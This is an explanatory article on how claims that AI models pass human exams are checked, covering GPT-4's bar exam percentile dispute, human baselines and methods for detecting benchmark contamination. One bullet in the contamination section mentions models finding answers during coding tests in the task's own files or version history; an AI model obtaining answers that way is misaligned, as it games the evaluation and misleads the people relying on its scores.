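# AI Exam Scores as Evidence of Progress: How the Claims Are Checked and What They Show

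## What it means to say that an AI model passed a human exam

An AI exam result is an AI model's score on a test written for people, such as a bar exam, a medical licensing exam or a university entrance exam. The models are now almost always large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a given text and can therefore answer written questions. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Developers publish exam results when they release a new model, researchers publish them in journals, and newspapers report both, usually with the word "passed".

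A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A *standardized exam* is a test that people take and examiners mark under uniform rules. An exam becomes a benchmark once someone gives it to several models and scores them the same way. A model is *human-competitive* on a test if it scores at or above a stated human reference. The reference may be a pass mark, a percentile (the share of a reference group that scored below a given score) or the average of a group of experts. The term means little without the stated reference, because a pass mark and an expert average can differ widely on the same exam.

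AI researchers were testing their systems on exams long before ChatGPT. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual reasons: exams are measurable and easy to understand, and they come from outside the AI field, so a machine's score can be compared with a person's. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was less enthusiastic. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014), he granted that exams have one major advantage, which is that the public readily understands what a pass means, but he considered even that a mixed blessing.

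### From the question paper to the headline

AP Art History is one of the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take, and it is scored from 1 to 5. OpenAI gave it to GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT, and described the procedure in an appendix to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

Someone first has to turn the exam question into a *prompt*, the text (and sometimes images) that the model receives. For multiple-choice exams, OpenAI put solved questions before the real one. One of them was about the event that came just before Honoré Daumier's picture of the photographer Nadar. It included four options, an explanation that the event was a court decision that photographs could count as art, and the answer, C. Such examples show the model how to set out a good answer, with the explanation first and the letter last. Human candidates don't get solved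 examples in the exam room, though anyone who has worked through a practice book has had much the same help beforehand.

The model then generates its answer piece by piece, partly by chance. The tester controls how much chance is involved by setting a number called the *temperature*. At 0 the model takes the most likely continuation, and at higher values its answers vary more. OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation at temperature 0.3 and took the answer letter from that explanation. On some other exams, its testers obtained the letter in a separate step. OpenAI attributed this inconsistency to mismatched code and thought it was minor. The testers then compare the letters with an answer key.

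OpenAI handled the essay part of the same exam differently at nearly every step. The prompt contained a plain instruction and one good sample essay from a different exam, which was meant to prevent unnaturally terse replies. If a question included a picture, someone described it in words, and in art history a careful description may include some of the analysis expected from the candidate. GPT-4 wrote each answer once, at temperature 0.6, and one or two outside contractors with experience grading such essays marked it. The essay scores therefore depend partly on human judgment. OpenAI didn't try alternative essay prompts because expert grading took too long.

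LifePrompt, a Japanese AI company, has given the University of Tokyo's entrance exam to AI models every year since 2024. It gives the models the papers as images and does not let them search the web. 황 (2026) reports in *2년 전엔 탈락했는데…챗GPT, 도쿄대 입시 ‘수석 합격’ 점수 받아* that teachers from a large cram school mark the written answers by the standard they apply to real candidates.

Next, marks become a *scaled score*, the figure that candidates see on their certificates. Sometimes the conversion is simple. For the multiple-choice sections of the GRE, the American test for graduate school, OpenAI used the formula

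scaled score = 130 + 40 × (share of questions right),

so GPT-4's 163 in the quantitative section means that it got 82.5% of the questions right. For the AP exams OpenAI entered the multiple-choice and essay marks into a calculator from a public study site, which follows the official scoring guidelines of 2019–2020. In art history the result was a 5, the top mark.

The last step is to compare the model's score with human scores. About 14% of human candidates get a 5 in AP Art History, so OpenAI lists GPT-4, which also got a 5, at the "86th to 100th" percentile. OpenAI then summarizes the results across all the exams as "human-level performance" on the majority of them.

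### Four claims in one announcement

On 15 March 2023 the Illinois Institute of Technology, where one of the researchers who tested GPT-4 on the American bar exam teaches law, put out a press release. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) contains four claims that reporters commonly run together:

1. The model got this score: 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers.
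2. The score equals that of certain people: 75% against a human average of 68%, and a place in the 90th percentile.
3. The model has the ability that the exam certifies in people: it can perform "complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans".
4. AI is advancing fast: from zero to nearly 76% on the multiple-choice part in roughly four years.

Any one of these can hold while the next one fails, and each needs its own evidence.

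The evidence for a score is the record of the run: the questions, prompts, answers and marks, and ideally a repeat by somebody else. Even a careful record can leave some details unsettled. OpenAI reports GPT-4's bar exam score as 298 and the press release reports it as 297, though both figures apparently come from the same collaboration with the legal AI company Casetext. OpenAI also ran the multiple-choice questions on a version of GPT-4 from 1 March 2023 and the essays on a version from 23 February, so "GPT-4's score" on an exam with both parts combines results from two slightly different models. Neither point changes the conclusion that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, because the highest pass mark in the country is Arizona's 273.

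Comparing a model's exam score with people's scores requires knowing who those people were and how they scored. Comparing it with a pass mark is easier, because licensing bodies publish the mark. The claim that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam is much less secure. Researchers have disputed it because, as *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* points out, the bar examiners release no official percentiles.

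Davis criticized the inference from score to ability. Examiners ask about what people find hard and leave out what Davis says "any fool knows", such as that a watermelon will not fit in a sandwich bag and that folding it will not help. In a person, mastery of the hard material is a fairly reliable sign of knowing the rest, but nobody has established that link for machines. Davis went through the 75 questions of a sample SAT physics test and found eight that drew on knowledge of the everyday world, most of them only slightly. He also expected that programs would need major advances in the explicit representation of knowledge to pass such tests. He was arguably wrong about that, since language models came to pass them by another route. His main argument still holds, because a physics score is not evidence of everyday knowledge, even though a language model of 2026 may well have it.

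OpenAI also tested a version of GPT-4 without image input on AP Art History, and it also scored a 5. In the multiple-choice part, this version received a meaningless file name in place of each picture, and in the essay part it had the written descriptions. A student who gets a 5 has presumably learned to look at works of art, but this model was shown none during the exam. OpenAI was more guarded about GPT-4's ability than the press release. The abstract of its report calls the model "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" in the same sentence that announces human-level exam results.

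Estimating the speed of progress requires at least two measurements that differ in the model and in little else. The bar exam series may not meet this condition, because it starts with a zero for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Blind guessing on a paper with four options per question earns about a quarter of the marks, so a zero suggests that GPT-2 failed to give usable answers at all. The first part of the rise in scores may then reflect the ability to follow a format as much as knowledge of law.

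### Exam-taking before GPT-4

Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot Project in 2011 ("Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo). NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives its targets as a high score on the national entrance test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own exam in 2021. In a 2015 mock exam the program got 511 points against a human average of 416.4. The researchers estimated that this would give a real applicant an 80% chance of admission at each of 474 universities, SoraNews24 (2015) reported. A year later the program got 525 of 950 points. Although its marks had risen, its standard score slipped to 57.1 because the human candidates had also done better, according to DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016). The site prints this score as a percentage, but Japanese standard scores put the average at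 50 and one standard deviation at 10 points. The program remained far short of the 80% that the University of Tokyo required.

Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was tested on a lower-level exam, the science exam that New York State sets for eighth-graders. In 2019 it answered 91.6% of the test questions correctly, up from 59.3% for the best system in 2016. Clark and colleagues checked the result on exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when they assembled their data, and Aristo averaged 93.3%. The score is sound, but it covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which the team estimated make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Aristo had also trained on earlier science questions, including old papers of the same exam. When the researchers doubled the number of options and chose the added wrong answers to fool the system, its scores fell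 by about 10%, even after retraining. The researchers did not claim that Aristo answered questions as a person would, or that it had passed eighth-grade science, which would have been too strong.

ChatGPT needed no training of that kind, which is a large part of why its results drew so much attention. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) reported that GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, still trailed human candidates by about 17% on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. The gap looked smaller in medicine. For *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (2023), Kung, Cheatham and colleagues took public sample questions for the three exams that license doctors in the United States, removed those with images, and gave the remaining 350 or so to ChatGPT in three formats: without answer options, with the options as candidates see them, and with a request to justify each choice. Two physicians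 marked every reply as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate.

The conclusion was that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold", which is about 60%. On the questions as candidates see them, ChatGPT scored 55.8%, 59.1% and 61.3% on the three exams when indeterminate replies were excluded, and 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7% when they were counted, as they would be for a human candidate. With every question counted, ChatGPT reached 60% in only one of the nine combinations of exam and format, scoring 61.5% on the third exam without answer options. Its scores also varied with the choice of questions. In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, ChatGPT got 64.4% and 57.8% on the examiners' free sample questions for the first two exams, but 44% and 42% on questions from a commercial study bank. In March 2023, Semafor's *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on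 the GRE, LSAT, AP English* nonetheless listed medical licensing among the exams that ChatGPT had made headlines for taking and often passing.

### The exam table of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI published its own table that month, with 34 rows. It took the questions from the latest public official papers or from practice exams in 2022 and 2023 study books, so it calls its bar exam "simulated". For most multiple-choice exams, it obtained two papers, adjusted its method on one, and ran the other once for the final score, which guards against tuning the prompts until the score looks good. OpenAI also said it had not trained the model specifically for these exams. The rows here show the range of results, with approximate percentiles in brackets.

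| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (of 400) | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) |
| LSAT, for law school | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Verbal (of 170) | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE Writing (of 6) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| AP Art History (of 5) | 5 (86th–100th) | 5 (86th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC (of 5) | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature (of 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
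| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (of 150) | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4's bar exam result became famous. Someone who had seen only its results in writing, literature and contest mathematics would have concluded that it was a middling to poor candidate and no better than its predecessor. These results all came from the same model in the same month, so the impression any such headline gives depends a good deal on the choice of exam.

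By late 2026 the best models outscore the top human candidates even on very hard exams. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores* (2026) reports a test by LifePrompt in which ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking got 503 of 550 points on the University of Tokyo's 2026 science exam, which the Todai Robot had once aimed to pass. The best successful applicant got 453. The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the 2026 Korean entrance exam, and Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies claim full marks for their models at the world's leading school mathematics contest. Models still do poorly on essays, at least in Tokyo, where the same ChatGPT model earned only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as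 world history.

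## How a model's score is compared with people's

Saying that a model scored in the top 10% requires choosing a group of people to compare it with and finding out how they scored. In March 2023, OpenAI said that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, and the argument that followed was mostly about the comparison group.

The bar exam takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions for 200 points, write six essays for 120, and complete two performance tests for 80. In each performance test, they draft a document, such as a legal memo, from materials in the question paper. Daniel Martin Katz of Illinois Tech, Michael Bommarito and two colleagues from Casetext gave all three parts to GPT-4. They circulated a draft in March 2023 and published the final version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, in 2024. They gave GPT-4 a total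 of 297 points, with 157 for the multiple-choice questions, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tests. OpenAI's total of 298 includes one more point for the multiple-choice questions.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to trace the 90th-percentile figure. The GPT-4 report explains how OpenAI calculated most of its percentiles, but not the one for the bar exam, and none of the score distributions it cites covers that exam. Katz and colleagues had mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote to their draft, citing "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". For Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, a reporter asked OpenAI about Martínez's findings. A spokesperson pointed to an appendix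 of the GPT-4 report, where the relevant line says only who ran the exam.

The chart came from Illinois. Until 2019 the state had its own bar exam, similar to the uniform one, and it published the percentile for each score. In the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

American bar exams take place every February and July. Most February candidates have failed before, and repeaters do worse than first-timers. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were repeating the exam, and in February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The same score therefore ranks higher among February candidates. A score of 270, the most common pass mark, is at the 58th percentile in the February 2019 chart but at the 37th in the July 2018 chart. GPT-4's score falls from about the 90th percentile to the 68th when the July chart is used instead of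 the February one.

Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeaters, and on the multiple-choice part they score 16 points lower on average than first-timers. Martínez therefore made two more estimates, one for first-timers only and one for first-timers who passed.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February 2019 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
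| Illinois candidates, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez also puts GPT-3.5 lower than OpenAI did, at the 2nd percentile among first-time test-takers rather than the 10th percentile OpenAI had given. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 therefore shrinks from 80 percentile points to 60, which he still considers impressive.

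In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile despite the correction and called it conservative. They said they had left GPT-4's high essay scores out of the calculation and had compared it with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, and anecdotal evidence suggested that law students were less well prepared afterwards. Neither reason answers the objection. The July chart is from 2018, also before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain the gap between the two charts. Leaving out the essays raises the July figure to the 86th percentile, but then the comparison covers only half of the exam. The abstract of the 2024 version relies on the pass marks and gives no percentile for the whole exam.

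### Working out the percentile

Martínez had no list of first-timers' scores. He had their average on the multiple-choice part, 143.8, which comes from the bar examiners, and he assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two numbers describe such a curve completely: the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. The share of people who score below x is then

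percentile = Φ((x − μ)/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

He used the examiners' published distribution of July scores to get the standard deviation, σ. He doesn't report its value, but his table of percentiles implies about 17.7. GPT-4's score of 158 is then (158 − 143.8)/17.7 = 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. Φ(0.80) is 0.79, which puts GPT-4 at the 79th percentile.

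To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone below 135, which is half of the usual pass mark of 270. About 31% of first-timers fall below that line, since Φ((135 − 143.8)/17.7) = 0.310. Among the rest, the share below GPT-4 is

(0.789 − 0.310)/(1 − 0.310) = 0.69.

The same steps show why GPT-4's percentile on the written part is so low in the last row of the table. Its score of 140 is slightly below the mean, at the 42nd percentile. Once the lowest 31% are removed, the only people left below it are those who scored between 135 and 140, and they make up 15% of the smaller group. GPT-4's score is the same in both rows, so the whole drop comes from the change in the reference group.

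The 15% is probably a little low, because the cut at 135 excludes candidates with weak essays who can still pass by doing well on the multiple-choice part. Martínez acknowledges this and expects the errors in the two parts to balance out.

For the whole exam, he doubled the mean to 287.6 and worked out σ from the pass mark and first-timer pass rate in New York, which has the most candidates. With the mean fixed, only one value of σ gives that pass rate at that pass mark. His percentiles imply a σ of about 35.4, twice the value for each half, which would be right only if everyone did equally well on both halves. With a more realistic correlation between the halves, such as 0.7, σ would be nearer 33. GPT-4's percentile would barely change, staying close to the 62nd among first-timers and rising from the 45th to about the 47th among those who passed.

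The abstract of his article gives the 48th percentile among people who passed, but the results and the main table give the 45th. The calculation supports the 45th for a score of 298. In his longer table, the 48th corresponds to a score of 300. The abstract of the working paper of the same title also gives the 48th, along with a 63rd percentile among first-time takers that became the 62nd in the published article. The 48th is therefore probably left over from a version in which he estimated σ differently.

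These figures are estimates, but no realistic assumptions would put 298 near the 90th percentile. For 298 to beat 90% of first-timers, σ would have to be about 8 points, and nearly 99% of them would then reach 270. But Katz and colleagues mention that roughly one in five fails at the first attempt.

### Which people to compare with

Martínez prefers to compare GPT-4 with first-time test-takers or, if the percentile is meant to show how it compares with lawyers, with people who passed. First-timers seem the better choice for a general claim about "test-takers", since that group includes each person only once and leaves out people retaking the exam after failing it.

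His estimate of the 45th percentile compares the model with people who passed on their first attempt, which is a harder standard than "the average lawyer". These people were selected by their scores on this exam, and some of them had a good day, so their average would probably fall somewhat if they all sat it again. The group leaves out lawyers who passed on the second or third attempt, who presumably scored lower. Its members had also just spent months preparing, and a lawyer ten years into practice might do a good deal worse.

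A high percentile also means less on the bar exam than on some other exams. Martínez points out that bar candidates gain nothing professionally from scoring far above the pass mark, whereas extra points on the LSAT can decide which law school admits an applicant. Some able bar candidates may have stopped studying once they felt sure of passing. The pass mark is the natural comparison for a licensing exam, and there is little dispute that GPT-4 scored above it.

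Reports can easily misstate which group a model was compared with, even when they set out to correct the record. Live Science gave the 48th and 15th percentiles as GPT-4's standing among people taking the exam for the first time, but those figures are for people who passed. The choice of group matters most when a score falls in the middle of the human range, where many people have similar scores. In the July chart, going from 290 to 300 raises a score by 11 percentile points. When a model beats the best successful applicant, as ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking did on the University of Tokyo's science exam, it makes no difference which applicants it is compared with.

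### Marking the essays

Martínez checked the multiple-choice score by repeating the test. He ran GPT-4 on the official questions 50 times, with two prompts and five temperature settings, and it got 75.6% right on average, compared with the 75.7% Katz and colleagues had reported.

The written half is harder to check because someone has to judge the answers. Two of the paper's authors, a tenured law professor and an attorney, marked them together on the usual scale of 0 to 6. They debated each mark and aimed to be strict. They also showed selected answers to peers, who rated them as highly or higher. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on the essays, with 5.0 for evidence and 3.5 for civil procedure. The markers seem to have read the answers critically, since they listed several outright mistakes, for instance in dividing the assets of an invalid trust.

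Bar examiners go about it differently, however. Martínez names three departures from the official procedure:

- Official graders have a detailed guide to each question. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from the state of Maryland, and nobody outside the examining board knows what marks those answers received.
- Official graders train for the job. The two authors were experts in law, but they report no training in marking this exam.
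- Official graders first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare results until they agree on what each mark means. The two authors knew that they were reading GPT-4, at least to begin with.

The cram-school teachers who marked LifePrompt's test in Tokyo came closer to normal practice.

Katz and colleagues concede that they could not reproduce the official process, and they invite readers to judge the answers for themselves. They also gave GPT-4 the questions in a more convenient form. A bar essay question has three or four parts, which human candidates see all at once and have about half an hour to answer. GPT-4 got one part at a time, lightly reworded into a full sentence, because the researchers noticed that it wrote more detailed answers that way.

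Converting marks into points is another difficulty. The published figures fit a simple proportion, since 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 70% of 120 and of 80 points gives the 84 and 56 points that make up the 140. In a real sitting, examiners scale the written marks so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice part, so the value of a mark depends on how the other candidates wrote. If Katz and colleagues did use the simple proportion, the 140 is not a scaled score in the examiners' sense, and the percentiles that Martínez calculated from it, the 42nd and the 15th, are less precise than they appear. The 140 is still plausible, because a mark of 4 generally counts as a pass and an average of 4.2 should therefore scale to a little above 135.

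Better marking would have to lower GPT-4's average written mark by about 0.8 to turn its pass into a fail. With 158 points from the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 needs 112 more to reach 270, which by the same simple proportion takes an average mark of about 3.4. The markers gave ChatGPT 3.0 for its essays and 2.8 for its performance tests, so GPT-4 would fail only if it deserved a mark closer to ChatGPT's than to the one it received. Martínez says the marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate". That is a bit strong for an error of 0.8, but an average error of that size across eight questions does seem unlikely.

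The percentile is more sensitive to changes in the essay score. Martínez writes that if GPT-4's essay score were 9 points lower, its percentile would fall to the 31st among July test-takers, the 24th among first-timers and below the 5th among licensed lawyers. By his own method, these figures fit only the written part, though readers could easily take them as figures for the whole exam. With the same 9-point drop, GPT-4's total of 289 would still be at about the 52nd percentile among first-timers and the 30th among those who passed.

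### What a human baseline has to state

Exam boards routinely collect human scores. Most AI benchmarks have no such scores, so researchers have to find people and test them. The result is a *human baseline*, the score of a described group of people on the same questions under stated conditions.

By that definition, the bar exam percentile is not quite a human baseline. GPT-4 answered the essay questions from July 2022 and a practice set of multiple-choice questions from earlier exams, while the people in the Illinois charts took different exams in 2018 and 2019. Scaled scores are supposed to adjust for such differences, but examiners calculate them from people's results, and an exam that is harder for people isn't necessarily harder for a language model to the same degree.

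"The human average" can refer to different groups. The 68% in the press release is an approximate national figure for the multiple-choice part. When Katz and colleagues write that GPT-4 beat humans in five of seven subjects, they use averages from BarNow, the bar examiners' study platform for students. In civil procedure, GPT-4 scored 61.1% and the students averaged 59%. Students on a study platform may differ from people taking the actual exam and may not try as hard, so a two-point lead could easily disappear with another group.

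In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) complained that machine learning had no agreed way of measuring people's performance for comparison with models. They noted that some studies do not even report how many people took the test or how expert they were.

The most detailed list of what to report comes from a neighbouring field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Developers who compare a model with people should report at least the number of people, their qualifications and their scores. Calling them "experts" is not enough without giving their field and level of education or experience. For full marks, developers must also report how they recruited the people, how uncertain the human score is, and whether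 the people took the same test as the model. Test-makers sometimes give people a shorter version to save money. They also sometimes grade people only on questions in their own specialty, which can raise the human score considerably, while the model has to answer everything. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

The standard includes an invented example of good practice. In it, 15 scientists with doctorates, 13 of them based in the United States, score 62% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The interval shows how far the average might move with another sample of similar people. Researchers could not safely conclude that a model scoring 70% is better than experts, because 70% falls within that interval. The interval narrows only with the square root of the number of people, so halving it would take about 60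 scientists instead of 15. Recruiting that many is expensive, which helps to explain why so many human baselines rest on small groups.

McCaslin and colleagues also ask how the testers got people to perform at their best, including what time, tools and pay they gave them. Bar exam candidates have 1 minute 48 seconds per multiple-choice question, half an hour per essay and an hour and a half per performance test, and they may not look anything up. Nobody pays them, but their careers depend on passing, and many have spent a lot of money on preparatory courses. A volunteer who gets a flat fee for answering difficult questions on a screen has much less reason to check an answer twice, and may score higher if paid for correct answers instead. A reader who doesn't know these conditions can't tell whether people scored below a model because they lacked the ability or because they had little reason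 to try hard.

Test conditions can also handicap the model. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what a test records, and competence, the ability behind it. People and machines receive a task in different ways, and that difference alone can lower a score. For example, each of the bar exam's performance tests ran to more than 5,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text, but the public version of ChatGPT could take in only 4,096. OpenAI had to supply a version that could take in more text, because otherwise ChatGPT would have done badly for a reason unrelated to law.

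AI companies did not fully meet the standard when it was new. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with it and found noticeable differences, though it looked at reporting as a whole, not just human baselines. The bar exam does well on some of the standard's criteria because its candidates are numerous, motivated and tested under uniform rules, which few purpose-made baselines can match. The more basic flaw in OpenAI's percentile claim was that it did not specify who the other test-takers were.

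### Does the model sit the exam with its books open?

Candidates can't take books into the bar exam, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect does, because training has condensed a huge amount of text into its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. On this view, the exam overstates the model's ability relative to people's.

People also study before exams. An American bar candidate has usually spent at least seven years in higher education, and a closed-book exam is meant to test what he or she remembers of it. The rule forbids looking things up during the exam, and GPT-4 worked without outside sources. Katz and colleagues list retrieval from such sources among the techniques that might improve on their result. A model also can't look up the right page in its parameters as a person could in a library. GPT-4 got about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong,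 many of them on standard points of law.

The objection is therefore not very strong as a complaint about fairness, but it has more force as a version of Davis's argument about what a score means. People who remember many legal rules have usually also practised applying them, whereas a model trained on far more text than anyone could read might earn marks for recall without being as good at applying the rules. Whether bar scores predict legal work is a separate question, but the exam itself offers a partial check on whether a model can apply the rules it recalls.

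The performance tests are open-book for everyone. Candidates receive the statutes and cases, set in an imaginary jurisdiction, and are warned not to assume that a familiar-looking case is the one they know. Remembering real law helps little and can mislead. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on these tests than on the essays, which require candidates to know the law, but it averaged 4.2 on both. If its marks had come mainly from a better memory, we would expect it to score clearly lower on the performance tests. This is weak evidence against the objection, because there were only two performance tests and the same people marked them without an official guide.

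Researchers could properly test Martínez's objection by giving human candidates the same multiple-choice questions with and without a law library. If the candidates scored much higher with the books, the objection would matter a great deal for this exam. But they would have less than two minutes per question, so they might hardly have time to use the books.

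## Whether the model had already seen the questions

Martínez's open-book objection concerned the general knowledge of law that a model picks up in training. It would be worse if the model had been trained on the exam itself. Researchers call this *contamination*, meaning that test questions or answers, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. A contaminated model may choose option C because the question and that letter appeared together in its training text. This raises its score without making it better at new questions of the same kind.

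### How questions get into training data

Developers train language models on text that they collect in bulk from the internet, and exam questions can end up in it without anyone cheating. Exam boards publish old papers with their answer keys. Candidates argue about the hard questions in forums, teachers post worked solutions, and researchers translate popular benchmarks or copy them into new collections. Developers also train models on practice questions, and those written to resemble a particular test can be very similar to the real questions.

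Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways in which an answer can reach a model:

- The training data contain the question itself, in any wording or language.
- They contain the source behind the question, such as the published case report that a medical question draws on.
- They contain a later event that gives the answer away, for example the discovery of a gene that the question asks the model to predict.
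- They contain so many questions on the same pattern that the model can follow the template without the intended reasoning.
- The model finds the answer during the test, on the web or in the test files. In coding tests, SWE-bench among them, the corrected code has sometimes been sitting in the task's own version history.

Keeping a test secret only keeps copies of its questions out of the training data. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 41 documents, about half of them evaluation papers, and the coders found none that addressed all five possibilities. The coders often disagreed on details, so the audit's finer percentages are shaky.

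Contamination can also distort a trend, because scores on a leaked test can rise at a different rate from the skill behind them, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues. The effect can also fade and then return. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports on small models that had test questions mixed into their early training. Their scores jumped, then sank to the level of models that had not seen the questions as training on other text continued. After the final training stage, in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, an advantage of more than 2% reappeared in nearly every case. A developer who checked just before that stage could have concluded that the leak did no harm.

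### Searching for traces

The obvious check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers look for long runs of words that appear in both, then remove the documents that contain them or at least report how many questions they found. Companies rarely let outsiders search the training data. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, point out that readers therefore have to trust the developer, that filters have failed because of programming errors, and that developers search only for the benchmarks they have thought of.

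Text matching also produces false positives and false negatives. It can wrongly flag a reading test that uses passages from Wikipedia, because nearly every model has trained on Wikipedia but may not have seen the questions. It misses reworded or translated questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model reached the level of GPT-4 after training on reworded test questions that text matching would not catch.

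To make the search easier, some benchmark makers put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every test file. The string should occur nowhere else, so a developer can discard any document that contains it. Outsiders can also give a model the first half of the string, and if the model completes it, the model has almost certainly trained on a document that included it. But the string keeps questions out of the training data only if developers filter for it, and people who copy a question into a forum usually leave out the string. A model that completes the string might have learned it from a page about the benchmark that contained no questions. Exam papers written for people normally have no such string.

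### Tests on the model itself

Oren and colleagues devised a check that needs no access to the training data. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. If the order of the questions in a test file is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than any other order. Training on the file tends to raise the probability of the published order, because the model learns which question follows which.

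In the simplest version, the tester joins all the questions into one text, gets its probability from the model, and repeats this with the questions shuffled. With *m* shuffles, of which *k* turn out more probable than the published order, the result is

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

If none of 100 shuffles scores higher than the published order, p is 1/101, so a model that had not seen the questions would get this result by chance about 1% of the time. Stronger evidence would require many more shuffles, each of which takes computing time. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into segments, compared the published order with the average shuffle within each segment, and tested whether the average difference across segments was above zero.

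They tried this on a model they had trained on Wikipedia and ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared in the training data 10 or more times, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. They then examined well-known public models of the time and found little sign of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the same test to small models from Google, Meta and Mistral and did find signs of exposure to several multilingual test sets.

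The order test is of limited use for exams. It needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models, and it cannot detect reworded copies. The order of questions on an exam is also seldom arbitrary. On the mathematics paper of the Korean university entrance exam, each position has had the same type of question and the same number of marks since 2022, so a model could assign a higher probability to the original order because it matches the usual format, even if that paper was not in its training data.

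A more direct approach is to see whether the model will write out the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four recent *base models* (models that have not been through the final training stage) this way in November 2026. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

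Some of the output is hard to explain unless the model had already seen the questions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval and then wrote out the next four in order with their official solutions, including the misprint "examble". Qin and colleagues recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

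| Base model | HumanEval problems written out | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but the right-hand column isn't an estimate of ability. ERNIE's score on HumanEval falls from 100 to 3.66 because it had written out all but a few of the problems, and it could perhaps have solved many of them without having seen them. The recalculation does show that nobody can take ERNIE's lead at face value.

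Even an exact match does not always show that a model has seen a question before. The benchmark WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it. All four models reproduced the second sentence for 13% to 14% of the test. A model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on the questions, so Qin and colleagues do not call such models clean. Their method also requires control over when the model stops writing, which is possible with a downloadable model but not with a product such as ChatGPT.

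### Altered questions and new ones

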